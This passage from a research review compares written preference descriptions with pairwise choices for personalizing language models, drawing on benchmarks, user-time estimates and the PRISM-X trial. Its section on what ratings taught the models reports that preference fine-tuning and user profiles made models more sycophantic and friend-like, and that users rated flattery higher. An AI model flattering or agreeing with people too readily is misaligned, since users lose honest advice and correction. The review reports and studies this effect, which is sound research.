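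These gains may overstate how well tastes carry over to new prompts. PRISM can include several pairs of answers to the same prompt, and Yu and colleagues split the pairs into training and test sets at random. So the most similar earlier prompt could be the test prompt itself, with attributes already fitted to a choice between another pair of answers. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare EXACT with a model trained on everyone's choices. Such a model did about as well in the PRISM analysis described earlier, though on different test data.

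### Preferences stated outright and preferences only implied

A written preference carries over to later prompts only if the model still follows it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested cases such as a user who dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Those models are now old, and forgetting wasn't always why they failed. On restaurant questions, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview from 50% to 98%.

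Many users never state their preferences and only hint at them while asking for something else. These hints may be all a system has if the user provides neither written preferences nor pairwise choices. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, had synthetic users reveal the same preferences in four ways. GPT-5 did best when the user stated a preference directly, worse when the user mentioned it in passing, and worst when the user only implied it, through tone or through experiences described over several sessions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did best with direct statements.

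The implied preferences were clear to people, who picked the suitable answer 96% to 98% of the time after reading only the relevant conversations. But when Qwen3-235B had a long history and a search tool that retrieved the five most relevant exchanges, a judge model rated its awareness of the preference at 4.5 out of 5 when users had stated it directly and 3.7 when it was implied by experiences they described. A memory system that summarized earlier sessions raised the second score to 4.3. Models also did worse when they had to extend a preference to a new topic, as in suggesting eco-friendly cleaning products to someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics.

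*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, December 2025) is a benchmark with 1,000 simulated users who revealed their tastes mainly through hints, such as mentioning a favourite dish in an email they wanted polished. GPT-5 models personalized correctly 40% to 55% of the time, while guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice version. The OpenAI models tested averaged 49% on tastes that matched stereotypes about the user's background and 33% on tastes that went against them, so some of the correct answers probably came from stereotypes. Shortening the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 made no significant difference, which suggests that the models had more trouble interpreting the hints than finding them.

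Training helped a model with only 4 billion parameters outscore GPT-5-Chat on the multiple-choice questions, 55% to 46%. The model learned to keep a written summary of each user. Newer models' scores varied widely in the part of *HorizonBench* (2026) where users only implied their preferences, some of which changed over time: Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49% and GPT-5 14%. These results date from April 2026, so they don't cover the strongest current models.

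Behaviour can be even harder to interpret than hints. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from more than a million anonymized social media actions. They accepted a long-term taste as real only after about 20 explicit actions, such as likes, or 100 implicit ones, such as lingering over a post, whereas a user could state the same taste in one sentence.

### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

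Models can also apply a preference where it doesn't suit the reader. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a stored profile that included preferences such as a humorous tone or emoji, then had them write to lenders, lawyers and tax officials. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each recipient. One model explained a user's rental history to a tenant-screening company in the voice of a comedian, comparing the empty section to "a salad bar at a donut convention".

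The table shows how often four of the models applied a preference that didn't suit the recipient, before and after an instruction to use only suitable ones. The last column shows how often they applied suitable preferences after the instruction.

| Model | Unsuitable, before | Unsuitable, after | Suitable, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 85% |
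| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 85% |

The instruction only slightly reduced how often the models applied suitable preferences, which was 87% to 89% of the time without it. It works as a general condition on everything in the profile, so text can correct much of the harm from a preference the user stated too broadly. But Yoon and colleagues tested only clear-cut cases, and the models still made mistakes.

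*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models recognize when a stored preference is irrelevant to an everyday request, such as when a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. People recognized this 86% of the time. Four models did so only 6% to 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, although their instructions told them to judge whether each preference applied. The paper's remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference to count. In tests with several stored preferences, this raised models' accuracy from 40% to 52%.

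Comparisons could also teach a model when to use a written preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* takes this approach by having users judge answers that use the same remembered information in different ways. A user can then reject a joke in a letter to a lender without having anticipated that situation.

### Which input suits which preference

The table compares a short written description with about ten pairwise choices.

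| Kind of preference | Written description | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| A rare but absolute limit | One sentence, if the user remembers it or the system asks | If 1% of answers break the limit, ten random pairs include one 18% of the time |
| Different tastes in different situations | One sentence with a condition; without one, models often apply the preference too widely, as Yoon and colleagues found | A single weight averages the situations; EXACT can separate them if an earlier prompt was similar |
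| A fact about the user | The user states it | Only if one of the answers mentions it |
| A wish about a topic not yet raised | The user can state it in advance; models are worse at inferring it from other preferences, as Guo and colleagues found | Only if the same features matter in the same way |
| How much one quality is worth in terms of another | Only if the user knows; in the test of OPEN, people's own rankings predicted less well than inferred weights | Choices show it directly, but may exaggerate the most prominent quality |
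| A taste without a name | Only by pointing to an example | Only if a feature captures it |
| A moderate amount of something | The user can write "medium length" | A weighted sum may never rank it first; an ideal point can |
| A quality that no candidate has | The model can write a new answer that has it | Selection from a pool can't supply it |

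## Which works better for real users, and at what effort

Making ten pairwise choices usually takes longer than writing a short description, so a fair comparison has to measure the user's time as well as the quality of the answers.

### What a comparison costs in minutes

Papers on personalization usually report how many questions a user answers, not how many minutes this takes, but for text the time can be roughly estimated from reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that speed, ten comparisons of two 250-word answers, or 5,000 words in total, take about 21 minutes to read. Writing a 50-word description of one's preferences might take three minutes, most of it spent thinking. Both times are rough estimates, and people who skim will finish the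 comparisons faster.

The difference in time nearly disappears when the answers are short or visual. Ten pairs of 50-word answers take about four minutes to read. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people each compared 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens in roughly 2.5 to 4 hours, or 15 to 24 seconds a pair. At that pace, ten pairs take about as long as writing the description.

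A tenant who wants a letter has to read one draft anyway, so choosing between two drafts adds only the second, which takes about a minute to read if it is 250 words long. A written description of preferences also adds work if it fails, because the tenant reads a disappointing draft and then has to work out what to change.

Pădurean and colleagues say that writing out preferences is demanding, yet they rate the user load of text methods such as PAD as "low", the same as UserAlign's. Typing one sentence therefore counts as the same effort as reading ten pairs of dinner suggestions. The tests of GATE and OPEN made effort more nearly equal by giving every participant five minutes, but they measured how well a system predicted people's choices rather than how much people liked what it wrote.

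The sum changes if a system can reuse what it learns. This table spreads the user's time over all the prompts it serves, assuming three minutes for a description and 21 for ten choices:

| Time per prompt | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description, reused | 3 minutes | 18 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Ten choices, weights reused (as in PReF) | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 seconds |
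| Ten new choices for every prompt (as in UserAlign) | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |

With UserAlign, a hundred letters would take 35 hours of comparing, or 21 minutes each. That may be worthwhile for one important letter, but not for everyday use. With PReF, the effort per prompt becomes trivial for a regular user, provided the user's weights are accurate and remain so. Six ordinary PRISM conversations were far too few to recover those weights.

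### Ten choices against a written prompt

PRISM participants each wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave, whatever the task. Shenfeld and colleagues used these texts as prompts, and the resulting answers had a win rate of 61.9% against unpersonalized ones. PReF's answers had a win rate of 76.7% after five choices from each user and 80.2% after ten.

A language model picked the winning answers, and no participant judged any of them. Most of the choices in the data also came from GPT-4o simulating the participants. PReF had learned its base functions from the same kind of simulated choices, so it could fit the simulator's general preferences in addition to each participant's, an advantage the written prompts did not have.

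In the same paper, a single reward model trained on everyone's choices, without personalization, had a win rate on PRISM around ten points below PReF's. That puts it at roughly 70%, still above the written prompts. These figures suggest that nearly half of PReF's lead over the prompts required no information about the individual user.

Making ten choices between 250-word answers takes about 18 minutes longer than writing a description. Even if the 18-point lead is accurate, the user would need roughly 100 prompts to recover that time, assuming each extra win saves them one bad draft, or about a minute of reading.

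### PRISM-X: asking the same people two years later

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited people from the PRISM study back after about 22 months, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from four unnamed models in random positions, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. Everyone did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, a topic that reflected their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing.

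The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on everyone's pooled 2023 ratings and another on the same ratings labeled by rater. The fourth model received information about the participant in its prompt.

For the pooled copy, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the original model. For the personal copy, they used P-DPO, which adds a code e_i for each user i. When the user has preferred answer y_c to answer y_r for prompt x, the loss is

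α ℓ(e_i) + (1 − α) ℓ(e_0),

where

ℓ(e) = −log σ( β log [π(y_c | x, e) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x, e) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, and β controls how far π can move from π_ref. The code e_0 is generic and shared by all users, and the model uses it for anyone who has supplied no data. The first term trains the model on this user's preferences, the second trains it on what people prefer in general, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

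Each personal code is a weighted sum of components that all users share, e_i = V w_i, where V holds the components and w_i the user's weights. Like PReF, P-DPO therefore assumes that people differ in a limited number of ways. If one component made answers shorter and another made them more formal, the code for the tenant with weights of 2 and 1 would be twice the first component plus the second. Real components need not have such clear meanings. PReF scores finished answers, whereas P-DPO puts the code at the start of the prompt as ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers that take the place of words, and trains the writing model to respond to them.

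The participants had already done the work for this personalization in 2023, when they rated an average of about 45 answers each. Most of those answers were around 50 words long, so reading them would have taken roughly ten minutes, not counting the time spent writing prompts.

| Model | First choices | Rating after conversation, compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
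|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on pooled data | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalized prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but most of the improvement came from the pooled data. In the ratings, pooled fine-tuning achieved about three quarters of the gain from personal fine-tuning, and the personal model had a small but statistically significant lead of 1.5 points. The difference between the two in first choices was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). They didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after a conversation.

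The fine-tuned models led on all four topics, including emotional wellbeing, which wasn't a separate topic in the 2023 conversations. The prices were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for what they preferred.

### Why personalized prompting came last

The result for prompting is less damaging to written preferences than it looks, because PRISM-X never gave a model a participant's statement of preferences alone, in its original words. For some participants, the model's prompt held only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment. For the others, the prompt also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their demographics, their statement of preferences, and their past conversations and ratings.

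Shorter answers explain most of the penalty for personalized prompting. The opening answers averaged 262 characters with personalized prompting, 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned models. The odds that a participant would choose an answer rose by 57% with every extra 100 characters. At that rate, the 44-character difference alone would lower the odds of choosing the prompted model over the generic one by 18%, and the actual drop was 20%.

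By the same rule, the fine-tuned models' extra length would give them an advantage of 1.25. The actual figures were 1.31 for pooled fine-tuning and 1.46 for personal fine-tuning, so length could account for most of the pooled model's lead but not all of the personal model's. When Kirk and colleagues held length constant in a regression, the personal model kept a significant lead over the generic one, and the penalty for prompting disappeared from first choices and rankings. The personal model's remaining lead is the best sign in the study that it learned something from individual data beyond writing more. Still, longer answers also differ in content, so a statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effects of length and content.

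Ratings also depended on the type of prompt. Models with demographic prompts averaged 52, and those with written profiles averaged 59. Personal fine-tuning averaged 65, which puts the generic model at about 59. On average, then, the profiles neither raised nor lowered ratings, and the demographic prompts caused nearly all of the penalty. The type of prompt made no clear difference to first choices, however.

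Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small open models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and didn't optimize the prompts. A fair test of written preferences would give the user's own words to one of today's strongest models.

### What else the ratings taught the models

Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they flattered and agreed with people too readily. On a ten-point scale graded by GPT-5.4, sycophancy rose by 0.50, relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63, and specific, concrete content by 0.46.

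With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.1 for relationship-seeking and 4.9 for specificity. A tenant who picks the draft that praises their patience may be choosing it for the praise, and a model trained on such choices will learn to praise. PRISM-X lasted less than an hour per person on average, which is too short to show whether people would tire of such responses or be harmed by them.

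Using text instead of fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that personalization consistently made them more sycophantic, mainly because of the user profiles, and narrowed the range of their answers. Asking a model to review its own answer removed superficial mentions of the profile but not the deeper effects. A user can write "tell me when I'm wrong" in a description, whereas a system that learns from choices will infer this only if the user keeps picking answers that disagree with them.

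### Preferences people still endorse, and methods they accept

At the end of the PRISM-X session, participants saw the statement of preferences they had written in 2023. By then, 32% of them used language models daily, up from 5%. Even so, 92% agreed that the statement still represented their preferences. When Kirk and colleagues invited them to edit it, 47% made changes, which averaged 121 characters.

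This is good evidence that a written description can stay useful for a long time with light editing, so it takes little effort per prompt. It doesn't show that written descriptions are more stable than choices. People easily agree with their own earlier statements, especially general ones such as "be honest and polite", and might have written something different from scratch. By contrast, the ten people who repeated 68% of their choices after three days couldn't see their earlier answers.

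Participants also rated six ways of personalizing a model for usefulness, comfort and control. On a 100-point scale, learning from written instructions averaged about 76 and learning from ratings of answers about 73. Using the full chat history averaged 64, demographics 61, psychological characteristics 50, and facial expressions or eye movements 36. People were almost as willing to judge answers as to write instructions, but they were warier of systems that learn without asking, even though these require the least effort from users.

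### How far to trust simulated users

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's demographics, written preferences and description of their values. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's real conversations with the four models and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The table shows how often the simulated user picked the participant's favourite model in each version, and how closely its full ranking matched the participant's (Kendall's tau).

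| Source of the ranking | Named the favourite | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| Participant's own ratings of the same conversations | 69% | 0.57 |

As a group, the simulated users did much better. Their estimates of each model's overall popularity correlated almost perfectly with its popularity among real users (0.98 to 0.99). But the version that read the real conversations got the value of individual data wrong, ranking pooled fine-tuning above personal fine-tuning when real users preferred personal fine-tuning.

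The order of the models also biased simulated users, though it barely affected people. The simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position best 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. Varying the order can cancel out this bias, but other differences are harder to correct. Simulated users wrote in polished prose, praised the models and repeated phrases from their profiles. They preferred general policy debates, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income, while real people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

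GPT-4o is an old model and better simulators exist, but the choice of simulator can also change a result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on retail customer service, and the agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The agents had lower success rates on hard tasks and higher ones on moderately difficult tasks with simulated customers than with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

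Most personalization research doesn't include the human checks that would expose such errors. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, reviewed 31 personalization papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and found only two that ran studies with real end users. They also built a tool that writes research reports for a particular scholar, and interviewed 21 people who used it. The users were satisfied with 73% of its output but pointed out nine kinds of error, such as profiles that overstated their expertise. Language models' predictions of the users' satisfaction were never better than always guessing the most common verdict.

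### Why individual data added more in one study

PReF's win rate was about ten points higher than a shared reward model's. The comparable gap in PRISM-X looks smaller, at about two points. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the first choices in that study imply that personal fine-tuning would beat the generic model 59% of the time, and pooled fine-tuning 57%.

The most likely reason for the difference is that some choices came from simulated participants and others from real people. A simulated participant acts out a short profile, so its choices follow from a few traits, and five or ten choices reveal a lot about those traits. Real people's choices are noisier and depend more on the situation, as the earlier analysis of PRISM ratings showed.

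The personal model in PRISM-X was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on conversations from 2023 and tested on new ones from 2025, while PReF was trained and tested with the same simulator. PReF also learned from many simulated judgements of each pair, which makes differences between users easier to find, whereas the real users in PRISM did not rate the same pairs.

The methods also differ. PReF searches for words that raise an individual's estimated reward, whereas P-DPO uses ten soft tokens to steer a model that has also learned the tastes users share. Those tokens may have steered the model too weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the pooled model was already partly personalized. If people returned to the topics they had raised two years earlier, the model could have learned what they liked from the kind of prompt they wrote.

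If noise is the problem, more choices per person would widen the lead of personal fine-tuning, but if people mostly want the same things, more choices would hardly help. PReF's test with 28 volunteers doesn't show which explanation is right, because it had no shared reward model for comparison.

### Newer trials with people

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and longer trial at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations with each person in one group, a profile based on a survey in another, and no personal information in a third. The survey took a median of 26 minutes, longer than it would take to read ten pairs of 250-word answers.

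Participants noticed the personalization, but neither kind made the chatbot seem significantly more useful or competent. After the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take its advice than the group without personalization, though the gap later narrowed. The survey asked about people's lives, hobbies and personalities, not how they wanted a model to answer. Spending 26 minutes on such questions may help less than writing one sentence of instructions.

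Another study suggests that models often use such facts badly. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, drew facts about users from real conversations and had three people judge whether using them improved answers to new prompts. The judges rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones, even though the models received only facts that most judges had considered relevant. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral. Language models gave the personalized answers higher marks than people did, and several open models gave higher marks to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's interests, though such mentions made no difference to people's ratings. The judges did not know the users, however, and might have missed details that the users would have liked.

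Smaller trials have been more favourable. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people preferred a personalized assistant's answer to an unpersonalized one in 62% of comparisons. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) is more relevant to the choice between the two kinds of input because it compared learning from feedback with persona prompting. Three volunteers judged 96 single answers and 100 tutoring sessions. Learning from feedback won about 56% of the time in both tests, counting ties as half a win. Across both tests it won outright 90 times and lost 66 times, a lead just small enough that it could be due to chance. The volunteers judged how well the answers fitted preferences the researchers had assigned, not their own. Some UserAlign participants did follow their own tastes, but that trial had no written description for comparison.
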